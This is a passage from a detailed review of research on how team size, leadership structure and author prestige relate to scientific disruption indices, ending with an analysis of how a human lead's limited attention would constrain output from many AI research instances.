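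They also found a natural comparison in the journal *PNAS*, which in 2011 introduced a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. Articles in the two formats had similar numbers of authors and citations, but those in PNAS Plus had 57 references on average, compared with 41 for the rest. Among 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015, the PNAS Plus articles had scores slightly closer to zero, and the length of their reference lists accounted for the whole difference. According to the fitted model, doubling the number of references brings a score closer to zero by about 0.4 standard deviations. (The paper gives 0.6, which does not follow from its own coefficient.)

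This test used the size of D and ignored its sign. It shows that long lists move scores towards zero, but not that they make disruptive papers look developmental. Authors also chose the format, so the longer papers may have differed in content from the shorter ones.

Petersen and colleagues then examined team size in 7.8 million articles published in 1,000 journals between 1995 and 2015. They compared each paper's D with the average for its journal and year, and adjusted for how many references and citations it had. D now rose slightly as teams grew beyond about three authors. But the difference between two authors and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they consider too small to matter for science policy. Their result is better evidence that team size hardly affects D than that large teams are more disruptive.

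### Five years or ten

Petersen and colleagues counted citations for only five years after publication. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team size and its negative impact on the disruption index*, argue that this short window explains the positive effect of team size. Small teams' papers often go unrecognized for years, so a five-year window misses many of the citations that would eventually make them look disruptive.

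To test this, they fitted one of Petersen and colleagues' models, including its adjustments for references and citations, to 1.9 million papers from six separate years between 1995 and 2019. They counted citations up to 2020. Papers from 2015, which had five years of citations, showed the positive effect that Petersen and colleagues had reported. The effect was negative again for papers with ten or more years of citations.

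The papers with longer windows were also older, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of window length from the effect of age. Lin, Li and Wu therefore scored 676,831 papers from 2005 with both a short and a long window. The relationship between team size and disruptiveness again changed sign between the two windows. They describe the long window as 20 years, although a paper from 2005 could have had only 15 years of citations by 2020.

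The positive effect of team size that Petersen and colleagues found apparently depends on both a short citation window and adjustments for references and citations. In the raw data that Huang and Xie analysed in 2026, D fell with team size even when they counted citations for only two years.

There is a good argument for a long window, since a paper's score can take more than ten years to settle. But a long window may also bias the scores. Small teams cite older work, and after 20 years other scientists may have stopped citing that work simply because of its age. That would raise small teams' scores even if their papers had displaced nothing.

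### Three hundred and twenty versions of the same analysis

The two sides used different databases, citation windows and adjustments, so it was hard to tell which choice caused the disagreement. Leibel and Bornmann addressed this with a multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat the analysis with every combination of the choices they consider reasonable and examine the range of results.

They began with 8.6 million publications from 2000 to 2005 and kept only those whose references were all in the database, because missing references inflate D. Just 187,103 passed. Further requirements, such as having at least ten references, reduced the sample to 108,322 papers, about four fifths of them in biology and medicine. They then varied six choices:

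- The version of D. To count in B, a later paper need share only one reference with the focal paper in the original, but at least two, three, four or five in the other versions.
- The citation window, which was five years, ten years, 15 years or everything up to 2023.
- Whether to adjust for the number of citations.
- Whether to adjust for the number of references.
- Whether to leave out papers with extreme numbers of citations or references.
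- Whether to use author fixed effects, which compare papers by the same person.

These choices give 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 models. In 222 of them (69%), D fell significantly as teams grew. It rose significantly in 38, and the other 60 showed no significant effect. For the same papers, each additional author lowered D by 0.024 standard deviations with the choices of the 2019 study, but raised it by 0.006 with those of Petersen and colleagues.

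Adjusting for the length of reference lists, which had dominated the dispute, raised the estimated effect of an additional author by an average of only 0.0013 standard deviations. Adjusting for citations raised it by 0.0049, and adding author fixed effects lowered it by 0.0075. Replacing the original D with the strictest version raised it by 0.0077.

Longer citation windows also raised the estimate slightly, by up to 0.0017, whereas Lin, Li and Wu had found that longer windows lowered it. The two results may be compatible, because Leibel and Bornmann averaged over all 320 models and Lin, Li and Wu used only models that adjusted for both references and citations. But the conflicting results cast some doubt on whether the length of the window explains most of the disagreement.

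Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the models they considered hard to defend. They required author fixed effects, because creative people may prefer to work in small teams. They also required an adjustment for citations, to allow for citation inflation, and excluded the five-year window as too short. As team size increased, D fell significantly in 58 of the 60 remaining models and rose significantly in none.

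The agreement among these 60 models partly reflects how they were chosen, since author fixed effects push the estimate down. There is a good reason to include them, though, regardless of how they change the estimate. Adjusting for citations pushes the estimate up and is more debatable. If large teams attract more citations because of their size, the adjustment may remove part of the effect it is supposed to reveal.

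Leibel and Bornmann could not decide whether to adjust for the number of references, so they kept models with and without the adjustment. Someone with a radically new idea may have few predecessors to cite. Physicist Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper on the h-index, a measure of a scientist's citation record, started a new line of research and listed only six references. If disruptive work tends to have short reference lists for this reason, comparing only papers with lists of equal length hides a real difference in disruptiveness.

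The effect is very small in any case. On average across the 60 models, going from two authors to seven lowers D by about 5% of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.0006 on a scale from −1 to +1. The largest estimate is 8%. The gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruptiveness is 30% of a standard deviation. That figure is probably too high, because the sample has only about three papers per author and some people will look disruptive by chance. Even if the true gap were half as large, it would be three times the average effect of five more co-authors.

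These figures come from the 2025 preprint. The version that *Quantitative Science Studies* published in March 2026 covers 180 equally plausible models instead of 60, according to a summary of Leibel and Bornmann's article. The main conclusion is the same. According to LMU Munich's announcement of the article, the small teams' advantage is robust, but it varies greatly in size and is too small to justify far-reaching policy recommendations.

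### Equalising the reference lists

In October 2026, Huang and Xie went further than Petersen and colleagues and argued that large teams are clearly more disruptive. They analysed 47.1 million publications from before 2020 in OpenAlex, an open database of research, all with at least five references and one citation. The citation requirement disproportionately excludes single-author papers, 39% of which had no citations, compared with 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors.

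They found that D falls steeply as reference lists lengthen, turns negative at about 11 references and reaches its lowest point at about 30, after which it stays close to zero. The curve was similar for teams of every size. D also varied much more with the length of the reference list than with team size.

To see how much of the fall was mechanical, they shuffled the citations at random, which removes any information about whether a paper displaced its predecessors, while keeping each paper's numbers of references and citations almost unchanged. D still fell by 0.0141 as reference lists lengthened, about 85% of the 0.0165 fall in the real network.

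However, shuffling also removes nearly all of B, because later papers now cite a paper together with its sources only by chance. When B is zero, D cannot be negative. Scores in the shuffled network fall towards zero but never below it, whereas the average in the real network becomes negative. The experiment shows that long reference lists push scores towards zero, but it cannot explain why some papers score as developmental.

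Huang and Xie next tried to remove the effect of the length of reference lists. They randomly deleted references from papers with two or more authors until the lists for each team size matched those of single-author papers in length, then recalculated D. D now rose with team size for every citation window from two to 30 years.

The deletions may well overcorrect. A single-author paper with 20 references keeps all its sources, while a team's paper with 30 might lose ten. If a later paper cites the team's work together with one of the deleted sources and none of the others, it now counts as citing the team's work alone. This raises the scores of team papers but not of single-author papers. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references raises D mechanically, and they present the procedure as a diagnostic test, not as an estimate of the causal effect of list length.

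Their own figures also complicate the claim that larger teams cite more references. In every period, single authors cited more on average than teams of two to five. In the 2000s, the average was 32.9 references for single authors, 27.9 for teams of four and 34.8 for teams of ten or more. The papers in the main deletion test date from before 1990, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, when single authors cited more on average than teams of any size.

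These averages do not refute Huang and Xie. A few single-author papers with very long reference lists could raise the average even if many others had short ones, and D changes most among papers with short lists. But much of the 2019 finding concerned the fall in D as teams grow from one author to ten, and the average reference list gets shorter over the first part of that range.

### Scoring a paper against one reference at a time

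Huang and Xie's alternative to D is the one-reference disruption index (oneD). To calculate it, they draw one of a paper's references at random and work out D as if it were the only one. They do this 30 times for each paper and average the results. A longer reference list then doesn't automatically increase B and R.

Suppose that 100 later papers cite a focal paper with four references, one famous and three obscure:

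| Reference | Papers that cite it | Of these, papers that also cite the focal paper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 400 | 70 | −0.09 |
| Obscure (each of three) | 20 | 10 | 0.73 |

For the famous reference, F is 30, B is 70 and R is 330, so the score is −40/430, or −0.09. For each of the three obscure ones, F is 90, B is 10 and R is 10, so the score is 80/110, or 0.73. The average of the four scores, oneD, is 0.52, which looks very disruptive. If the same 70 papers account for all the overlap, and no paper outside the 100 cites more than one of the references, the ordinary D is −0.09.

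To find out which index is more accurate, Huang and Xie tested whether each could be used to pick out 1,399 papers that had won prizes or similar recognition. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen paper from each collection of these papers scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. An index that couldn't distinguish the two would give a figure of 0.5.

| Collection | Papers | D | oneD |
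|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthrough of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Test of Time awards in computer science | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards in medicine | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Turing Award in computer science | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Disruption, as measured by oneD, rises with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. It is unclear how large the rise is. The main text gives an average of 0.19 for single authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more, a difference of 0.06, but the supplement gives the same difference as 0.019. The standard deviation across papers is about 0.15, so the first figure would be 0.4 standard deviations and the second about 0.13.

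Huang and Xie also point out that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same decades and areas of science. A few very large collaborations could account for much of this gap, since one paper with 1,000 authors among 500 papers would raise the average by about two.

### The reply of October 2026

Lin and colleagues answered in the same month, using the sodium condensate paper by Davis and colleagues as their main example. That paper has a D of −0.55 but a oneD of +0.61. Its most cited reference is the earlier rubidium experiment, which has more than 5,000 citations. The Davis paper scores −0.59 against that reference alone, but +0.89 and +0.96 against two older papers on magnetic and optical traps, which have about 350 and 150 citations. OneD gives these older papers the same weight as the rubidium experiment.

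The Davis paper is not unusual. Of the 107 Nobel-winning papers with a negative D, 106 have a positive oneD. A short derivation explains why. Suppose that N later papers cite the focal paper. If a of them also cite a particular reference, and b other papers cite the reference without the focal paper, the score against that reference is

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

The score is negative only if a is more than half of N. Since a cannot exceed the total number of citations to the reference, a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the focal paper cannot produce a negative score.

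For example, if the focal paper has 1,000 citations and the reference has 150, the lowest possible score is 0.70. This happens when every paper that cites the reference also cites the focal paper, which would normally be strong evidence that the two belong together. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, so the obscure ones usually dominate the average. If a longer list mainly adds obscure works, oneD moves closer to +1.

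This is a serious flaw in an index that is supposed to separate disruption from development. Huang and Xie also define a version of oneD that gives more weight to highly cited references, which might reduce the problem. In the invented example with one famous and three obscure references, weighting would lower the score from 0.52 to about 0.01. But they report results only for the unweighted version.

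The derivation also suggests another explanation for oneD's success with prizewinning papers. The obscure reference above has 20 citations, ten of them from papers that also cite the focal paper. The score is 0.73 if the focal paper has 100 citations and 0.97 if it has 1,000, although its relationship to that reference is unchanged. OneD therefore tends to be high for papers that are cited much more than their sources, as prizewinning papers often are.

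Huang and Xie showed that the number of references cannot identify prizewinners reliably, but neither they nor Lin and colleagues tested the number of citations. If citation counts identified prizewinners almost as well as oneD, the high scores in the table would be little evidence that oneD measures disruption. The result for team size has the same problem, because large teams' papers attract more citations on average, which could raise their oneD even if they displaced no more earlier work than small teams' papers.

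Lin and colleagues object to the prize test on similar grounds. In their data, Nobel-winning papers are more than ten times as likely as ordinary ones to be highly disruptive, but also three to six times as likely to be strongly developmental. An index that measured only importance would therefore do well on the test. To show this, they removed the sign from D, which erases all information about whether a paper disrupts or develops. The chance that a Nobel-winning paper outscored an ordinary one then rose from 0.78 to 0.89.

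That is a good argument against treating prizes as a test of disruption, but it does not explain all of oneD's advantage, since oneD achieved 0.97 in the same comparison. The reversal of 106 out of 107 papers also does not prove that oneD is wrong about them. Lin and colleagues used D itself to classify these papers as developmental, so the reversal shows only that the two indices differ. For the Davis paper, the history of the experiments gives an independent reason to prefer D's classification, but the other 105 would need similar scrutiny.

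A better test would use papers that experts had classified as disruptive or developmental without seeing their scores. The 20 scholars in the 2019 study provided such a list, but neither October 2026 paper reports how oneD performs on it.

### Does D depend on the length of the reference list?

The two sides contradict each other on how D changes with a paper's number of references. Huang and Xie found that D falls steeply as the number rises to about 30. Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend, whether a paper had one author, two, or three or more.

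Differences between the samples could explain part of this. Huang and Xie included every kind of publication in OpenAlex that met their requirements. Lin and colleagues used only journal articles, 9.4 million of them from 1900 to 2015, a sample one fifth as large. Items with very short reference lists are more likely to be editorials, comments or records with missing references, and a threshold of five references does not exclude all of them. A paper whose sources are missing from the database appears to have a short list and also gets an inflated D. Together, these two errors would make D fall as lists got longer, even if the real length of a reference list had no effect on D.

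Leibel and Bornmann's sample contains only papers with complete reference lists and at least ten references. When they applied Petersen and colleagues' analytical choices to it, D rose with the number of references. Their coefficients imply that a paper with 30 references scores about 0.6 standard deviations higher than one with ten references and the same number of citations.

This result is the opposite of Huang and Xie's, but it is consistent with how D is calculated. The average score in Leibel and Bornmann's sample is negative, and a larger R raises negative scores towards zero. The two results are not directly comparable, because Leibel and Bornmann's model adjusts for citations and Huang and Xie's curve does not.

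Both sides therefore overstate their case. Lin and colleagues are probably right that long reference lists do not lower D everywhere. But finding no trend does not mean that list length is harmless, because long lists still compress scores, as the *PNAS* comparison showed. Huang and Xie are right that comparing groups with different reference lists can mislead, but the size and even the direction of the bias depend on which papers are in the sample.

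Huang and Xie's preferred index, oneD, also has this problem. They acknowledge that it rises with the number of references over much of the range, and suggest that longer lists may contain different kinds of sources. Lin and colleagues found the same rise among papers with equal numbers of authors. If large teams do have longer lists, the rise would make them look more disruptive on oneD. Huang and Xie break down their oneD results by field, decade and citation window, but not by list length.

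### What the final test leaves open

Finally, Lin and colleagues compared papers with the same number of references. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be in the bottom 5% for D, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more. Longer reference lists therefore cannot be the only reason why large teams' papers are more likely to be strongly developmental.

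But this test covers only the developmental end of the scale. If five of 100 single-author papers were strongly developmental and five highly disruptive, while eight of 100 large-team papers were strongly developmental and eight highly disruptive, large teams would produce more of both kinds. To show that small teams have an advantage in disruption, Lin and colleagues would have to repeat the comparison for the most disruptive 5% of papers, and they report no such result. The 2019 study did find that single authors were more likely than teams of five to write one of the most disruptive papers, but it did not hold the number of references constant.

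The imaginary example is plausible because a paper with many citations has a large F + B relative to R, so its score is less compressed and more likely to be extreme in either direction. Since large teams' papers attract more citations, we might expect more of them at both ends of the range of scores. Lin and colleagues also do not report adjusting for publication year in this test, although a 1950 paper and a 2010 paper with 30 references each come from very different citation networks.

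Neither side appears to have published a further response by early December 2026. On the evidence so far, papers by large teams are somewhat more likely to be cited together with their sources, even when their reference lists are no longer than those of single-author papers. Leibel and Bornmann's comparisons of papers by the same author provide the best evidence on the average effect of team size on disruptiveness, which is negative but tiny. Huang and Xie have shown that comparisons based on D need more care than many researchers had taken, but they have not shown that large teams are more disruptive.

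An average effect this small could conceal large differences between teams of the same size. According to the blog post *Small teams disrupt? Maybe it was never about size*, Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou argue in a preprint that how people collaborate matters more for disruption than the number of authors. A team of ten in which one person directs the other nine may produce very different work from a team of ten equals.

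## How leading roles are shared within a team

If the way people on a team share decisions affects what they discover, it may explain some of the differences attributed to team size. A PI could then change a team's results without hiring or dismissing anyone.

The lead ratio (L ratio) measures one aspect of this structure:

L = authors in leading roles / all authors

A team of ten has an L of 0.1 if one member leads and 0.5 if five do. The ratio reaches 1 when everyone leads. Researchers call teams with a low ratio tall and those with a high ratio flat, usually with the boundary at 0.5.

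The ratio describes the team that wrote a paper rather than a whole laboratory. For example, a PI might plan ten projects, each with a different student, and publish ten two-author papers on which both authors led. Each paper would have an L of 1, even though the PI helps to direct all the work of an 11-person group.

### Inferring who led 16 million papers

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, introduced the L ratio, the share of a paper's authors who play leading roles. They collected 89,575 contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, about two thirds of them from *PLOS ONE*. They grouped the 25 most common activities by whether the same people tended to perform them. Conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing formed one group, which they called leadership. They counted the remaining activities,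 such as collecting data or commenting on a draft, as support. The average L was about 0.4.

Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which authors had led the work. Its inputs came from publication records and included each author's position on the byline, career age, past citations, and how closely the paper's topics and references matched their earlier work. They applied the network to 16,397,750 articles published between 1950 and 2015.

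Of the people the network classified as leaders, 79% had led, and it identified 79% of all leaders. In a team of ten with four leaders, it would typically pick out four people, three of whom had led. Across teams, predicted and actual L had a correlation of 0.66, so the predictions account for about 44% of the variation in L.

### What tall and flat teams produce

Xu and colleagues found that tall teams were less likely than flat ones to write highly novel papers and more likely to develop existing ideas. Tall teams' papers received more citations in their first ten years, but flat teams' papers received more after 20 years. Leaders published more papers in the same year when they worked on tall teams, whereas supporting authors published more on flat ones.

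The finding on development uses D with its sign reversed, so it has D's problems, including sensitivity to reference lists. The novelty measure avoids these problems because it does not use citations. It is high when a paper combines topic keywords that rarely appear together. Nobel Prize-winning papers were 2.5 times as likely as comparable papers to be in the top 1% for novelty, which suggests that the measure captures something important, though an unusual combination can also be a bad idea.

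But the novelty finding may be partly circular, because the network uses topics to predict who led the work. Suppose a chemist and a linguist write a paper that combines their subjects. Each has previously published on about half of its keywords, so the network may predict that they shared the lead. If they write another paper entirely about chemistry, only the chemist's earlier work matches, and the network may predict a single leader. Unusual combinations of topics could therefore raise the predicted L even if the two people divided the work the same way both times.

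### The same person on different teams

Xu and colleagues used author fixed effects to separate structure from talent. They also adjusted for field, team size, members' career ages and research funding. The L ratio remained statistically significant for all six outcomes: novelty, development, short-term citations, long-term citations, leaders' productivity and supporting authors' productivity.

The size of these effects is much less clear. The *Supplementary Information for Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* reports only the additional variance L explains, which is 167% for development, 121% for short-term citations and 17% for novelty. These percentages are presumably relative to what the other variables explain, so if those explained 1% of the variance in development, adding L would raise the total to 2.67%. Xu and colleagues also state that turning a supporting author into a leader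 may increase novelty more than changing the size of the team. Neither that document nor a later methods note, *Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams* (2022), gives coefficients for this comparison, so we cannot calculate how much more novel the work of a ten-person team would be with five leaders instead of one.

The controls they list include neither publication year nor the length of the reference list. They estimate that the share of teams with an L below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. D fell over the same decades, partly because of citation inflation. A scientist's early papers would therefore tend to have both a higher L and a higher D than later ones, even if team structure had no effect on D. Adjusting for career age probably removes part of this bias, but not necessarily all.

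They also found that Nobel laureates were 42% more likely than scientists in general to have published their first paper in a flat team. The same change over time weakens this finding, because laureates are mostly older and flat teams were more common when they started.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that causality remains unclear. Scientists may choose a team's structure to suit the problem, just as they may choose its size, and comparing papers by the same person does not rule this out.

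### A conflicting result from observed roles

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, used roles reported in contribution statements rather than predicted roles. They counted the authors who had "conceived and designed the experiments" on 141,550 papers that the publisher PLOS released between 2007 and 2015. Papers were less disruptive when a larger share of their authors had done this, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found for leadership in general.

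By their estimates, which adjust for team size, year, field, number of references and other factors, a team of ten with five people conceiving the work ranks about 2.2 percentile points lower for disruption than a team of ten with one. That is roughly the difference they found for six additional authors. When Zhao and colleagues matched similar teams, the difference ranged from 2.4 points, between teams where more than half the authors conceived the work and teams where fewer did, to 5.1 points, between teams where the share was above 80% and teams where it was 20% or less. These effects are modest, and adding the share to the model raised the variance the model explained from 4.55% to 4.77%.

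One possible explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Large*, point out that Xu and colleagues' definition includes supervising and coordinating as well as having ideas. People who share the management of a project may each feel free to try something, while people who must agree on one design may settle for a safe one. But the studies also differ in their journals and years, and only Xu and colleagues compared papers by the same person. Liu and colleagues calculated both measures for the same papers but did not relate either to disruption, which would have been a good test of their explanation.

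The ratios themselves also disagree. Xu and colleagues' definition of a leader includes anyone who conceived or designed a study, so their L should be at least as high as Zhao and colleagues' ratio on every paper. Yet Xu and colleagues report an average of 0.43 for *PLOS ONE*, and Zhao and colleagues report 0.54 for PLOS journals. Giving larger teams more weight would lower the 0.54 only to about 0.47. Xu and colleagues may have identified leaders more strictly than their description suggests. Whatever the reason, an L of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in different studies.

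### Team hierarchy in 15 countries

Liu and colleagues compared team structure in the 15 countries with the most papers in their sample. They used 150,817 contribution statements from PLOS journals and *PNAS*, and the same list of leading activities as Xu and colleagues. Tall teams produced 45.0% of the papers from China, 39.7% of those from South Korea and 36.2% of those from Japan. The share was 19.9% in the United States and 20.6% across all countries except China, South Korea and Japan.

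Larger teams were more hierarchical in every country, but team size explained little of the gap between countries. The average L was 0.197 lower in the three East Asian countries than in the other 12, and still 0.166 lower after adjusting for team size. The adjusted gap is equivalent to one fewer leader in a team of six. Teams of the same size can have quite different structures, so the number of authors is a poor substitute for a measure of hierarchy.

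Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that tall teams were more common in countries where people more readily accept unequal power, as measured by a long-established survey index. This index alone predicts a gap of 0.128 in L. The second is funding, which predicts a gap of 0.151. But they base their funding variable on how common tall teams are among papers supported by each country's main basic science agency. These papers are part of the national output whose hierarchy the variable is meant to explain, so the close match is weak evidence that funders cause the hierarchy.

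The statements may also reflect how people report their work, since a student who helped plan an experiment may be less likely to say so where juniors are expected to defer. The comparison also does not measure disruption or novelty, so it cannot show that hierarchy makes East Asian research less original, though Liu and colleagues suggest it might.

Their data also cast doubt on the long rise in hierarchy up to 2015 that Xu and colleagues inferred, because teams became flatter in all 15 countries between 2009 and 2016. PLOS journals and *PNAS* may not represent science as a whole, but the papers' authors reported their own roles.

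The way a team shares leading roles can also change while its members stay the same. Lin and colleagues examined 15,294 pairs of scientists who had worked together both on site and remotely. Both members of a pair helped to conceive the research in 33.5% of cases when they worked on site, and in 28.3% when they worked remotely.

### Who shares the lead

The L ratio gives every leader equal weight, although a famous professor and a first-year student who both "designed the study" may have had very different influence. *The golden cage of science* (Zhang, Bi and Zhou, 2026) therefore compared the prestige of first and last authors. In many fields, the first author did most of the work and the last author supervised it. The paper measured prestige by the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each.

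Among 5.3 million articles from 1990 to 2010, average D was highest, at about 0.013, when the first and last authors had similar prestige. When the last author was far more prestigious, average D fell to about −0.002, while median citations rose from about 10 to 38. The pattern held for teams of every size. Large teams whose first and last authors had similar prestige could be about as disruptive as small ones.

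Most of the advantage of "similar prestige" may come from pairs in which neither author is well known. Among pairs of near equals, those in the top prestige group had an average D of −0.0031, while those in the bottom group had 0.0148. Zhang, Bi and Zhou report that the separate effects of each author's prestige cannot fully reproduce the pattern, so the prestige gap between authors may still matter, but they cannot tell whether it causes the difference in D.

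It is more useful to compare papers with the same mix of authors in a different order. When one author came from the top prestige group and the other from the bottom, papers ranked about 4% better for disruption if the prestigious author came first. This may be because senior scientists notice more when they do the research themselves, as Shibayama and colleagues argued about heads of basic research laboratories. Senior scientists may also save their own time for their most unusual projects.

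*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) measured hierarchy by career age in 7.7 million teams and found that a flat structure was associated with greater impact. Xu and colleagues, however, measured hierarchy by roles and found that flat teams received fewer citations in the first ten years.

Sharing the lead may help most when the leaders know different things. At large facilities such as particle accelerators, visiting scientists bring a research question and staff scientists know what the machine can do. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied 273,109 publications from 76 facilities in *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026). They measured novelty by unusual combinations of cited journals, a measure that does not depend on D. After adjustment for team size and other differences, the predicted share of novel papers was 37.9% when staff shared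 the lead, 35.9% when staff only supported the work and 35.8% when no staff member was an author.

That is a difference of about two papers in every 100. Zhang, Li and colleagues inferred the roles with a network trained on Xu and colleagues' statements, so some of the same doubts apply. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because visitors with an unusual plan may need a staff scientist to help design the experiment, while those with a routine plan do not.

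### How Zheng and Hou measure synergy

In *Synergy, not size*, Zheng and Hou (2025) make the most ambitious claim that team structure matters more than headcount. They analysed 14.3 million papers in 19 fields and concluded that "collaborative synergy" accounts for 75–85% of the relationship between team size and disruption. However, their measure of synergy contains no information about how the members of a particular team worked together.

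To construct it, Zheng and Hou first calculate p(g), the share of all authorships in a field that are on papers with g authors. They then assume that scientists choose the team sizes that benefit them most, so the payoff to each member is proportional to how common that size is. They set the average payoff to 1, which makes it equal to the assumed cost of taking part. The synergy factor R(g) is the payoff per member multiplied by the number of members:

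R(g) = g × p(g) / (sum of p² over all team sizes)

For an invented field in which no paper has more than three authors, the calculation gives:

| Authors (g) | Share of authorships, p(g) | Payoff per member | Synergy, R(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.32 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.79 | 2.37 |

Every three-author paper in this field has a synergy of 2.37, whether the authors planned it as equals or one directed the other two. Zheng and Hou fit a smooth curve to these values before using them, but the curve still depends only on the field and the number of authors.

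The study's main analysis cannot separate synergy from team size. Within each field, it models disruption using team size and a curved function of team size, and whatever the curved function explains is attributed to synergy. But disruption falls quickly over the first few authors and more slowly afterwards, so a curve should fit better than a straight line however people collaborate. Even with the curve included, team size itself remained statistically significant in 18 of the 19 fields.

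The assumption about payoffs is also doubtful. Teams of six may be common because grants pay for them or because senior colleagues expect to be named as authors, not because six people work especially well together. Zheng and Hou acknowledge that they inferred synergy from publication patterns and did not observe it.

A separate part of their study compares teams with different members, matching papers on team size and other characteristics. D was about 0.015 higher when a team included someone whose earlier papers were among the most disruptive 10% in the field, and about 0.015 lower when it included someone from the most cited 10%. These differences are many times the 0.0006 that Leibel and Bornmann estimated for going from two authors to seven, although the two studies used different versions of D.

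Who is on a team may therefore matter much more than how many people are on it. But a scientist's past scores could predict later ones for reasons unrelated to originality. For example, the scientist may work on a subject whose older literature is missing from the database. Matching on team size does not remove this problem.

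## Predictions for the output of AI teams under a human lead

The findings on human laboratories suggest a simple argument about AI research:

1. When a research group under one PI grows, its output per member falls.
2. Whatever causes the fall also applies when a human lead directs AI instances.
3. Output per instance will therefore fall as a human lead runs more instances.

As in human laboratories, total output could still rise while output per instance falls.

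The first premise is reasonably well supported for laboratories of up to about 30 people. Cook and colleagues note that most earlier analyses of individual groups found that papers per member either fell with group size or had no relation to it. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* lists six studies of individual PIs, with mixed results: two found diminishing returns, one found constant returns, one found increasing returns, and two were unclear.

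The second premise is weaker because nobody has established why output per member falls in human laboratories. We can still ask whether each explanation would apply to AI.

### Which causes apply to AI

If output per member falls as a team of identical copies of one model grows, a more junior mix of staff cannot be the reason. A lead could change the mix by adding cheaper, weaker models, but would presumably know they had done so. Errors in counting staff should also disappear, since computer logs record how many instances ran and for how long.

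Communication can reduce output per instance, because instances spend time and computing power reading one another's messages. But unlike a PI, a lead can stop them from communicating or let them exchange only finished results.

Dilution applies whenever the lead contributes something that does not grow with the number of instances, such as a good choice of problem. A shortage of the lead's time applies as long as the instances need a person to choose their work, help them or check their results. Both reduce output per instance, but they affect total output very differently.

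### Dilution or a ceiling

Under dilution, each additional instance adds as much as the last, even though the average falls. The lead should therefore keep adding instances as long as each one's contribution is worth more than it costs.

The cost of an AI instance depends on the work. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic paid for its automated researchers, an instance running day and night costs about $3,700 a week, and 1,000 of them cost about $3.7 million a week. Much of the cost of such research may come from experiments, which still cost money when an AI does the research.

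A limit on the lead's attention has a worse effect. Suppose an instance finishes one result every two weeks, and the lead needs two hours per result to choose the question and check the answer. The lead can handle 20 results in a 40-hour week, which is what 40 instances produce. Another 960 instances would not raise total output, and output per instance would fall from 0.5 results a week to 0.02.

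If the lead divides 40 hours a week equally among 1,000 instances, each gets 2.4 minutes. With ten instances, each gets four hours. But the lead does not have to give every instance equal time. If 1,000 instances work on ten projects, the lead has four hours a week for each project. If they try 1,000 approaches to one problem and an automatic test reliably picks out the best 20, the lead can spend two hours on each of those.

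Without such a test, the lead would have little time for each failed task. OpenAI's agents finished without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If 1,000 instances each attempted one such task in a week, about 540 would fail or need help, and the lead would have less than five minutes for each.

### Why the human data cannot decide

Two of the curves that Cook and colleagues fitted to UK laboratories correspond roughly to these two possibilities. With x as the number of members besides the PI, they are:

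papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9x

papers in five years = 313.5 − 303.7e^(−0.0065x)

The first curve is the straight line that dilution predicts. The second levels off at 313.5 papers, as output might if the principal investigator ran out of time.

| Members besides the PI | Papers on the straight line | Papers on the levelling curve | Papers that one more member adds on the levelling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
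| 30 | 67 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 155 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 580 | 270 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,910 | 313 | 0.003 |

This table is only an illustration. The largest group in the survey had 31 people, so every row after the first is far outside the data. The ceiling of 313.5 depends on a slight bend in a nearly straight curve over a small range, so it is not an estimate of what a PI can supervise.

Within the survey's range, the line and the levelling curve fit almost equally well. The line scores better by about 1.2 points on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises the curve for its additional parameter, but this difference is too small to choose between them.

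A larger survey of ordinary laboratories might not help either. In the example above, the lead's time runs out at 40 instances, and data on groups of up to 30 would not show that limit. Evidence on what happens when one person directs hundreds of researchers has to come from AI teams.

### People reviewing what AI writes

Software companies provide the best evidence so far on human attention, because AI writes much of their code and people are supposed to approve it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year.

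The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of that rise was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier work and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 46% from AI. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold over the period, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

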